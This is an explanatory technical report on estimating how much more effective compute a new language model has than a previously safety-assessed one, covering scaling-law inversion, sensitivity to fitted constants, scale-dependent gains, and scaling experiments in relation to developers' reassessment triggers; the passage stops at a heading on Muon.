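# Estimating how much more effective compute a new AI model has than one already assessed

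## What an effective-compute multiple is and when a developer needs one

Effective compute measures an AI model's ability in units of computation. Two language models may take the same number of arithmetic operations to train and still differ a great deal in ability, because one developer had a better network design, a better training algorithm or better training text. Those advantages count as extra operations in a model's effective compute. The effective-compute multiple is the ratio of a new model's effective compute to an older model's.

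Several companies test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon. A full assessment is slow. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it meant mapping how people could misuse the model, testing a version without its safety mechanisms, allowing for the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker could add, and forecasting how far the results would improve before the next round. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened one part of its testing schedule from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. A developer that cannot repeat a full assessment for every new version needs a rule for when the old results still hold,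 and for some developers an effective-compute multiple was part of that rule.

### Training compute and loss

Training a language model means feeding it text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the whole process takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

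Hardly anyone counts these operations one by one. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* why training takes about six operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the network makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, or four more. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

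The estimate omits some operations, mainly those that grow in number with the length of text the network reads at once. By the paper's count, these equal all the operations the formula includes when the text's length in tokens is about twelve times the network's width, which is how many numbers the network uses internally to represent each token. For a width of 4,096, that length is roughly 49,000 tokens. The omission mostly cancels in a ratio between two models of similar width and reading length.

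Developers commonly measure the benefit of compute by the model's loss on held-out text, which the model never saw in training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over all positions, so lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 13.5%.

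Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell smoothly as model size, data or compute grew, provided neither of the other two was the limiting factor. When model size and data were balanced to get the lowest loss for a given compute budget (compute-optimal), the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a relation that held over eight orders of magnitude. With an exponent that small, doubling the compute cuts the loss by only about 3.4%, and quadrupling it by a little under 7%. If the loss starts at 2, quadrupling the compute raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to about 15.5%.

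*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports new training runs in which ordinary language models again follow approximate power laws of loss against compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the same regularity appears across many language and image tasks, though theorists have yet to settle why. The law has limits as a yardstick. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end of their range but expected the curve to flatten eventually. Their constants also depend on how they split text into tokens, so two losses are comparable only on the same text with the same tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, adds to the formula a loss that no amount of compute would remove, and treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental settings.

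### Why a count of operations is not enough

A curve of loss against compute applies to one training recipe, meaning a particular architecture, optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), body of data and set of settings. A different recipe gives a different curve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, represents a better recipe as a shift of the curve to the left, so that the model reaches the same ability with less compute. Effective compute is then the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. One of Epoch AI's examples is gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship of 2020. Training compute alone would predict similar performance from the two, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

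Suppose the last fully assessed model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a new model takes 2 × 10²⁵. The developer has also found a better optimizer and cleaned its data, so it can reach any given loss with half the compute the old recipe needs. Matching the new model with the old recipe would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the effective-compute multiple is 4×. Physical compute accounts for a factor of two, and the better recipe accounts for the other factor of two, which is its compute-equivalent gain. A developer that counted only FLOP would estimate the increase at 2×.

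The same 4× could come from quadrupling the compute and keeping the recipe, or from a recipe worth 8× on half the compute. The developer can calculate the ratio of physical compute from its own records, but somebody has to estimate the value of the recipe, because nobody trained the old recipe on 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The simple picture also assumes that the better recipe is worth the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI warns that the two curves may not run parallel, in which case a gain measured on small models would be wrong for a large one.

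### Anthropic's definition and the 4× trigger

The most explicit public definition is in a footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025. Anthropic describes effective compute as a metric based on scaling trends that accounts for both FLOP and algorithmic improvements. It defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to what would come from training the baseline model with K times as much compute.

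Under this definition, the increase is a gain in performance expressed as a multiple of compute. If a new model does as well as the baseline would have done with four times the compute, the increase is 4×, and the developer does not need to know which change in the recipe caused it.

"Pretrained" limits the measure to the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large mass of text. Much of a model's usefulness comes later, from further training on particular skills and from better prompts and software around it. Anthropic had no metric for these later gains, so it measured them by time. Six months' worth of them called for a full assessment, even if effective compute had not changed.

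The phrase "relevant tasks" matters as much, because the result can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted combination of datasets related to the capabilities it worried about, such as coding and science. A model that gained 6× on code and 2× on science could be above or below 4×, depending on how much code the mixture contains. Anthropic gave no weights in the footnote, where it called the method an open research question. It also reserved the right to replace the metric with another "in a similar spirit".

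Under the main text of its policy, Anthropic ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it was at least 4× ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or if the six months had run out. A company officer responsible for the policy could also order an assessment in other cases. If a model didn't qualify, no further testing was necessary; otherwise, the testing and the decision that followed were ideally to take no more than about a month.

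Anthropic also used this metric in a stricter rule. It committed that once a model required stronger security against theft, it would not train another model of comparable or greater capability until that security was in place. It defined "comparable or greater" as at least 1× the first model's effective compute.

Anthropic's rough figures for the industry indicate how often a 4× threshold would trigger a new assessment. It estimates that from about 2018 to 2024, the compute used for frontier models grew 4.2× a year and better algorithms multiplied effective compute by a further 2.8× a year, for combined growth of nearly 12× a year. At that pace, a developer would reach 4× in a little under seven months, compared with almost twelve months if it counted only physical compute. Anthropic also informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were worth a further 3× a year, but the 4×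 test doesn't include these.

Other developers chose different intervals. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to running evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google aimed to evaluate its models for every 6× in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The testing scope in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the risk-assessment process in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer include such an interval, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around Risk Reports.

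### What the number has to decide

A developer uses the multiple to decide whether the results of an old assessment still cover a new model or whether it has to test again. The multiple does not measure how dangerous the new model is, since a model at 3× may have picked up a worrying skill while one at 5× may prove harmless on testing.

For that purpose, a developer has to compare each new model with the last assessed model, however many releases have come in between. Suppose a developer fully assesses one model and then trains three successors, which have 1.8×, 1.7× and 1.5× the effective compute of their immediate predecessors. None of these steps comes near 4×. Relative to the assessed model, however, the second successor has about 3.1× the effective compute and the third about 4.6×, so the third needs a full assessment. Once assessed, it becomes the new reference, and the count starts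 again from 1×.

A developer often needs the estimate before training ends. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, which was necessary for its pausing rule because the rule was meant to stop a run before the model required stronger security than was in place. OpenAI's 2023 framework also called for evaluations before, during and after training. Until training ends, the developer has to rely on its planned compute, the results of smaller experiments and, once the run is under way, the loss of the partly trained model. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve gives a rough prediction of the loss after much longer training. An estimate of effective compute based on that prediction is even rougher, because quadrupling the compute changes the loss by less than 7%.

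The estimate must be more precise the closer it is to the trigger. A crude method will do if the multiple is near 1.3× or 12×. But if the estimate is 3× and could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true multiple could be anywhere from 2× to 4.5×. That range includes the trigger, so the developer still does not know whether the old assessment applies.

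## How the multiple is defined and calculated from a scaling curve

To calculate an effective-compute multiple, a developer starts from the scaling curve of the old recipe, which relates training compute to loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a bare power law. Most later fits add a constant, and the curve becomes

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

Here L(C) is the loss that the recipe reaches with training compute C. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no predictor can know every next word. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

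### Inverting the curve

The developer has the new model's loss and wants to know how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach it. Call that amount C_eq, the baseline-equivalent compute, and write R for reducible loss, meaning a measured loss minus L∞. Both models now have a place on the old recipe's curve:

R_old = A·C_old^(−α)

R_new = A·C_eq^(−α)

Dividing one line by the other removes A, and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives

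multiple = C_eq ÷ C_old = (R_old ÷ R_new)^(1/α).

The multiple is calculated from two fitted constants, L∞ and α, and the two models' losses, measured on the same text with the same tokens. The new model's physical compute is needed only to split the multiple into the gain from more compute and the gain from a better recipe. Dividing the multiple by the ratio of the new model's physical compute to the old model's gives the compute-equivalent gain from the better recipe.

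Suppose α = 0.1 and L∞ = 1.9, and the last assessed model has a loss of 2.40 and the new one 2.34. Reducible loss has then fallen from 0.50 to 0.44, so the multiple is (0.50 ÷ 0.44)^10, or 3.6×. If the new model took 1.8 times the physical compute, its recipe accounts for the remaining factor of two. If the new model's loss were 2.33 instead, the reducible loss would be 0.43 and the multiple 4.5×. A 4× trigger falls between the two, at a loss of about 2.335, so a difference of 0.01, less than half a percent of the total loss, decides whether the developer has to run a full assessment. Because of the tenth power, doubling the compute on this curve lowers the loss by only 0.033, so a small error in a loss becomes a large error in compute.

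### Sensitivity to the exponent and the floor

The two constants, α and the loss floor, are also uncertain. Suppose loss still drops from 2.40 to 2.34 and α is still 0.1. If the floor is 1.85, reducible loss falls from 0.55 to 0.49, and the multiple is 3.2×. If the floor is 1.95, reducible loss falls from 0.45 to 0.39, and the multiple is 4.2×.

Published floors differ by more than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 and lists values from 1.68 to 2.01 in other work. Much of the variation is real, because the floor depends on the text. But the estimate can also depend on the formula used. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted two formulas to the same set of training runs and got floors of 1.75 and 1.14. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determined the total loss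 but not how much of it was floor.

The exponent varies as well. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 on their own small models and contrast it with 0.154 from an influential 2022 study, which used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. The same two drops in loss are worth the following under each:

| Scaling exponent α | Reducible loss 0.50 → 0.44 | Reducible loss 0.50 → 0.43 |
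|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 3.95× | 5.1× |
| 0.100 | 3.6× | 4.5× |
| 0.154 | 2.3× | 2.7× |

With an exponent of 0.154, the multiple would reach 4× only when the reducible loss fell to 0.404. A developer who took an exponent from the literature could therefore conclude either that the new model needs reassessment or that it doesn't, depending on which exponent they chose.

Mixing constants from different kinds of fit is worse. Kaplan and colleagues' power law has no floor, so its exponent describes the total loss. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give that exponent as 0.057, against 0.155 to 0.178 for the 2022 study. They attribute the gap mainly to differences in which operations each group counted, how large its models were, and whether its formula had a floor. With an exponent of 0.057 applied to the total loss, a drop from 2.40 to 2.34 corresponds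 to 1.6× the compute. If the same exponent is wrongly used in the formula for reducible loss, the result is 9.4×.

A developer that fits both constants to its own runs can estimate the multiple more precisely than the ranges above suggest. Runs near the last assessed model show how steeply the loss falls there, and that slope equals α times the reducible loss. If the assumed floor is 0.05 too low, the reducible loss comes out at 0.55, and the fit lowers α from 0.1 to 0.091 to match the slope. If the floor is 0.05 too high, α rises to 0.111. In both cases the multiple stays at about 3.6× because the errors in the floor and α nearly cancel. Similarly, when Gundlach and colleagues refitted their curves with floors from 1.6 to 2.2, their estimates of total gain depended much less on the floor than on the exponents. The range from 3.2× to 4.2× therefore applies when one constant is changed and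 the other is held fixed. A developer most needs to measure the local slope well.

Even a good fit has to extrapolate, since nobody trained the old recipe at C_eq. Videau and colleagues tested this extrapolation on a published collection of 404 runs by hiding the runs that used the most compute, fitting curves to the rest and predicting the hidden losses. The simplest method, which fits a separate curve for each ratio of data to model size, was off by an average of 0.77% of the loss for models near the compute-optimal balance. On a loss of 2.34 that is 0.018, and an error of that size in either direction would put the example's 3.6× anywhere from 2.4× to 5.5×. The test was hard because it hid the top eight runs of every curve. A developer whose curve includes the last assessed model extrapolates less far and should do better.

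As the new model's loss approaches the old recipe's floor, the multiple grows without limit, and below the floor no multiple exists. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the gain is undefined, because the old recipe would need infinite compute to match the new model. In practice, a loss below the floor may mean only that the developer fitted the floor too high.

### Gains that depend on scale

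The inversion formula uses only the old recipe's curve, so it works even when the new recipe's curve is quite different. Many developers, though, will use small experiments to estimate the factor by which a new recipe increases effective compute, then multiply physical compute by that factor. This shortcut is safe only if the factor is the same at every scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such an improvement scale-independent. A developer who knew that an improvement was scale-independent would need to test it at only one size. For a scale-dependent improvement, the developer needs a function. Gundlach and colleagues define it as f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C ÷ f(C) performs as well as the old recipe with compute C.

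The C in this definition is always the old recipe's compute, which is easy to overlook. The new model took C_new operations, so the definition gives C_new = C_eq ÷ f(C_eq), or

C_eq = C_new × f(C_eq).

The developer has to read the gain at the baseline-equivalent compute, which is the quantity it is trying to find. Suppose the last assessed model took 10²⁵ FLOP and the new one 1.6 × 10²⁵, and the new recipe's gain is 2× at 10²⁵ FLOP and grows as the fourth root of compute. Reading the gain at the new model's own compute gives 2.25×, and so a multiple of 1.6 × 2.25, or 3.6×. But the old recipe would need more than 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new model, because the gain at that scale is 2.75×. Repeating the calculation with 2.75× gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where the gain is 2.9×, and further rounds settle at 4.7 × 10²⁵. The correct multiple is therefore 4.7×, which exceeds a 4× trigger that the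 3.6× estimate would have missed.

The gain grows in this way whenever the new curve has a larger exponent than the old one. If both curves share a floor, f(C) grows as C raised to the power 1 − α_old ÷ α_new, so exponents of 0.075 and 0.1 give the fourth root. Long extrapolations of such a gain are sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues used experiments at far smaller scales to estimate a total gain of 3,360× at 2023 levels of compute. Changing the gap between two recipes' exponents by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curve tied to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

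The multiple also depends on which recipe's scaling curve is used to measure it. In the example, the new recipe would have needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the old model's performance, and the new model used 3.2 times as much. The multiple is therefore 3.2× along the new recipe's curve, but 4.7× along the old recipe's. Gundlach and colleagues show a more extreme difference with a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, trained with ever more compute. The series appears to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. Compared with ordinary transformers, its gain is a constant 2×, so the yearly growth is zero. Anthropic's definition measures every gain against the baseline model, so it uses the old recipe's curve.

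Even the constant 2× is in doubt. Gundlach and colleagues took it from the literature as a rough figure, and Forethought points to two studies with higher estimates, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. A developer that switched to this design between assessments would therefore have little reason to trust a multiplier measured at a single small scale.

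### From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

The best-documented scale-dependent gain came from dividing the same training compute differently between model size and data. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues derived in 2020, ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed larger models, and the new rule is named after it.

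They also fitted a formula with a separate penalty for having too few parameters, N, and for having too few tokens, D. With the rounded constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, it is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

Choosing the best N and D for each compute budget turns this into a curve in compute alone, with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154, the value quoted earlier from the 2022 study.

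Gundlach and colleagues took the formula as the truth and compared the two ways of dividing a budget. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they assign to 2023, the figures work out as follows:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.526 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.431 |

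Kaplan's rule produces a large model trained on too little data. Moving compute from size to data raises the penalty for limited size by 0.10 and lowers the penalty for limited data by 0.20, and the total penalty falls from 0.526 to 0.431. By the inversion formula, this drop corresponds to a 3.7× gain in effective compute, which matches the gain that Gundlach and colleagues report.

The gain grows with scale because the shortfall in data widens as the budget increases. Their formula gives almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is within the range Kaplan and colleagues used to train their models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had already estimated a gain of 1.75× for a model on the scale of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 4× for one on the scale of PaLM (Google, 2022, 540 billion parameters).

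These estimates are similar but apply to very different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues give PaLM 1.44 tokens per parameter, which implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 200 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues found 3.7×. At PaLM's compute, the formula of Gundlach and colleagues gives about 26×, because their version of Kaplan's rule would call for over two trillion parameters and fewer than 0.1 tokens per parameter, and nobody built such a model. Ho and colleagues compared the best loss that Kaplan's own law predicts with the compute that the newer law needs to reach it. Entering PaLM's real size and data into the Hoffmann formula gives a gain of about 3.6×, close to their 4×. A developer comparing two actual models should therefore use their real sizes and token counts, not the ones a rule would have recommended.

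The fitted constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* and report that the precision of the data exponent, which they give as 0.2849, makes a big difference to how well the formula matches the runs. With their four-decimal constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 3.0×, compared with 3.7× using the rounded ones. Parameter counting can also affect the constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that three plausible ways of counting the parameters of the 2022 models, which differed by up to 15.2%, gave essentially the same results. But when they added or subtracted a fixed number of parameters for every model, up to about 40 million, the exponent for size ranged from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor from 1.565 to 1.897. This distortion was deliberate,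 and large relative to their smallest model, which had 42 million parameters. However, a study makes an error of the same form if it leaves out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Pearce and Song found that putting them back raised the exponent for size from 0.135 to 0.366.

### Models trained on more data than is compute-optimal

Developers now often depart from the compute-optimal balance in the other direction, training a small model on far more data than is optimal. This makes training less efficient, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. In that case, "effective compute" can have two meanings.

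Effective compute can mean two things. The physical reading is physical compute times a recipe multiplier, which the developer measures on balanced models and applies to every operation the new model used. Ho and colleagues use a similar definition, in which they scale up a model's parameters and data by the efficiency gained since a reference year, then calculate compute from the result. The performance reading is the compute of a balanced model that is trained with the baseline recipe and performs as well as the new model. The two readings give the same number for balanced models if the recipe's gain is constant.

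The physical and performance readings differ as soon as a model is out of balance. Suppose the last assessed model is the balanced one in the table, with 5.8 billion parameters and 373 billion tokens. The developer keeps the recipe, halves the parameters and uses eight times as much data. Physical compute rises 4×, and because the recipe has not changed, the physical reading is also 4×, enough to trigger an assessment. By the Hoffmann formula, the penalty for size rises to 0.25 and the penalty for data falls to 0.13, so reducible loss is 0.378 and the performance reading is only 2.3×.

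Counting physical compute causes an unnecessary assessment here, but it can also lead the developer to skip a necessary one. Suppose the developer does assess the small model and then trains a balanced successor with 12 times the compute of the original. The successor has only 3× the physical compute of the small model, so it seems to fall short of the 4× trigger, but in performance it is 12 ÷ 2.3, or about 5×, ahead. A developer that alternates between the two styles could take large steps in ability without any step reaching 4× in physical compute.

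Anthropic's definition is based on improvement in performance, so it fits the performance reading, although outside commentators were unsure which reading Anthropic used in its 2024 estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The performance reading is also better for deciding whether old test results still hold, because compute that did not improve the model gives no reason to expect new abilities.

The method is harder to apply before training, when the developer has to predict the loss of the unbalanced model. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently, but Videau and colleagues found that raising both lowers the loss by more than the formula predicts. On the high-compute, data-heavy runs in their test, the formula was off by 1.94% on average. Their own version, which adds one exponent linking the two penalties, was off by 0.42%. If errors of these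 sizes applied to the small model above, the older formula could put its multiple between 1.2× and 4.9×, and the newer one between 2.0× and 2.7×.

Once the model exists, the developer can measure its loss instead of predicting it. The developer still needs the baseline recipe's balanced curve, which depends on the right balance between tokens and parameters. Videau and colleagues found that at ten times the compute of the runs they fitted, the two formulas give balanced token-to-parameter ratios that differ by about a factor of ten.

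## Scaling experiments that compare two training recipes at several sizes

The inversion formula requires the new model's loss, which nobody knows before the full training run. A developer can still estimate the new recipe's gain in effective compute by training small models with both recipes. Because the gain may change with scale, the developer compares the recipes at several sizes, each using several times as much training compute as the one before.

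### How to run a ladder

1. The developer picks a held-out text and keeps it for every run. Both recipes have to split it into the same tokens.
2. It picks a range of sizes, and gives each model the same balance of tokens to parameters as the full run will have.
3. It tunes each recipe separately at each size. The setting that most often needs retuning is the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step.
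4. It trains every model to the end and fits a scaling curve to each recipe's losses.
5. It picks a loss that both recipes reached, and divides the compute the old recipe needed by the compute the new one needed. On a graph of loss against compute, this ratio is the horizontal gap between the curves.
6. It extends both curves to the scale of the full run and reads the gap there.

Some researchers fit only the old recipe's curve and use the inversion formula, as in *SNOO* (2025), which proposes an optimizer. This gives the gain at one scale, but a developer needs both curves to see whether the gain changes with scale.

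Tuning can take more compute than the ladder. Suppose the full run will take 10²⁵ FLOP and the ladder has five rungs, evenly spaced on a log scale from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP. Training both recipes once on every rung takes about 3% of the full run's compute. Trying eight learning rates on every rung, with full-length runs, raises that to 23%. Gundlach and colleagues also tried eight rates, but gave each trial only 5% of the tokens. Doing the same on this ladder would bring the total to about 4%. They then fitted a power law for how the best rate changes with model size, and used it to set the rate for the real runs.

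This kind of rule can fail at sizes larger than those used to fit it. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports that the best learning rate can curve upward at larger scales, so a straight-line rule fitted to small runs sets it too low. Its runs went up to 707 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, still far below a frontier model. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned optimizers at 12 combinations of model size and data, then fitted formulas to predict the best settings for a larger, 1.2-billion-parameter model. When they ran a full search at that size for one optimizer, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. On the example curve in the previous section, 0.003 corresponds to a difference of about 6% in compute.

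Training every model to the end also matters, because the recipe that is ahead halfway through may not be ahead at the end. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while this happens.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues compared three families of models, training each at several sizes. The first was a modern Transformer. The second, which they call the Retro Transformer, undid four changes that designers have made to the Transformer since 2017, to the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. The third was a single-layer LSTM. The Transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All of them trained on the same web text with the same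 tokens.

Each run trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual number, so that no run would stop before reaching its most efficient point. For each model family, the researchers took the lowest loss any model had reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law A·C^(−α) to the points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

| Model family | Scaling exponent α | Constant A |
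|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

Because the LSTM's exponent is much smaller, the gap between the curves widens with compute. The modern Transformer is 7.9× more efficient than the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29× more efficient at 2.5. At 2017 levels of compute, the fits give about 77×. The two exponents imply that the gain grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles each time that compute increases tenfold.

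The models compared at a reducible loss of 3.4 were very weak. That is a total loss of 5.3, at which the typical probability of the correct token is about 0.5%. The fitted curves give a gain of 7.9× at that loss, while comparing individual training runs gives 5.9×. The 29× gain already relies on extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only after nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the largest LSTM run took roughly 10¹⁷ by the usual formula. The 77× gain requires extrapolating even further, though it is not far from outside estimates. Ho and colleagues attribute a 60× gain to the same transition, and another group estimated 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

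In the other two comparisons, the slopes differed little. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference between Transformers trained with SGD, an old and simple optimizer, and Transformers trained with AdamW. AdamW belongs to the Adam family of optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, and most developers have used it as their default. The modern and Retro Transformers had almost the same slope, and the researchers treat the gain between them as independent of scale.

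The small difference between the exponents might matter to a developer working to a 4× trigger. With exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, the gain grows as compute to the power 0.043. If both curves continued unchanged, the gain from the modern recipe would be 2.2 times as large at 10²⁵ FLOP as at 10¹⁷ FLOP.

### Extending the curves to full scale

Step six is the weakest because it assumes that both recipes keep their exponents far beyond the largest run, that the fitted floor is right, and that the rules for choosing settings still work. Either recipe could meet all three assumptions on the ladder and fail one of them at larger sizes.

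Epoch AI criticized an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The experiments ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, or to under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, but the curves extended to 10²³. Epoch AI also notes that the finding of scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The researchers had little compute, and their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The revised paper still extrapolates about as far. It reports a 352× gain from the LSTM to an early-style Transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, around 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

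Extrapolation can turn a small gain into a large one. If a new recipe has a compute gain of only 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP, the largest size tested, a developer might be inclined to ignore it. But if the new recipe's scaling exponent is 0.1 and the old one's is 0.09, the gain grows as the tenth root of compute and reaches 3.5× at 10²⁵ FLOP. With the exponents swapped, a recipe with a 1.4× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP would need about 2.6 times as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss at 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

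The difference between 0.09 and 0.1 is hard to measure. Over a ladder spanning two orders of magnitude, those exponents change the gain by a factor of 1.6, which corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.024 on the example curve from the previous section. Wen and colleagues counted settings as near-optimal if they came within 0.0064 of the best loss they found. If the developer's tuning of the old recipe falls short by that much at the largest size and is perfect at the smallest, the measured gain at the largest size is about 14% too high. Extending a straight line through the two ends for another five orders of magnitude then gives a gain 1.6 times too large.

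*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) confirms that this problem occurs in practice. Separate fits for each optimizer gave constants that changed substantially from one resampling of the runs to the next, even though the predicted losses were similar. The paper proposes fitting the exponents once, on a reference optimizer, and then fitting only a few scaling factors for each of the others. This makes the comparison more stable, but sharing exponents means assuming that the gain is the same at every scale. The method therefore can't test whether the gain changes with scale, which is often what the developer wants to find out.

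The best remedy is to run larger scaling experiments. If the largest uses 1% of the full run's compute, the results have to be extrapolated over two orders of magnitude, compared with four or five in the published studies. In the example with exponents of 0.1 and 0.09, the gain changes by a factor of 1.6 over two orders of magnitude and 3.2 over five.

### Under-tuned baselines

If the old recipe's settings are badly chosen, it needs more compute than it should, and the comparison overstates the new recipe's gain. Wen and colleagues found that researchers proposing new optimizers had often compared them with AdamW under settings taken from GPT-3. On a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast. Researchers had reported gains of about 2× for many of the new optimizers. After tuning every optimizer carefully, Wen and colleagues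 found none that beat AdamW by more than about 1.4×.

Tuning can go wrong in less obvious ways. The paper that introduced Sophia, one of the optimizers with a claimed 2× gain, did tune AdamW's learning rate. But the software used did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW's best rate is much lower on unshuffled text. With proper shuffling, Sophia showed no significant gain over AdamW on models under 500 million parameters.

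Researchers long believed that SGD was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues found only a very small gap with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues copied those settings and still measured a gap of 1.67× on a small Transformer, but it did not grow with scale. They could hardly train larger batches with SGD, which limits how well the result applies to frontier runs. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports a very different result. On five tiny Transformers trained with a constant learning rate, loss fell with an exponent of 0.021 under AdamW and 0.005 under SGD. If those exponents held, AdamW's advantage would grow almost sixfold with every tenfold increase in compute. The different settings probably explain the disagreement, and a developer who ran only one of these experiments would not have known that the other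 result was possible.

The LSTM results could have the same weakness. Gundlach and colleagues avoided one poor setting by training without dropout, a standard LSTM technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. On the LSTM's scaling curve, that difference is equivalent to about 8× more compute, as much as the whole gain they measured at the higher loss threshold. They warn that they may have missed other good settings, because researchers have published very little on how to scale LSTMs.

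Under-tuning the new recipe is the more serious error, because it hides part of the gain and the developer may skip an assessment it needed. Under-tuning the old recipe inflates the multiple, which at worst causes an unnecessary assessment. The old recipe should be as well tuned in the scaling experiments as it was in the run that produced the last assessed model. Settings the developer chose for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP may be wrong at 10²¹, and reusing them there would make the old recipe perform worse than it should. But if the developer adds a tuning trick it discovered later, the old recipe looks better than the assessed model was, and the estimated multiple is too low.

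### Muon

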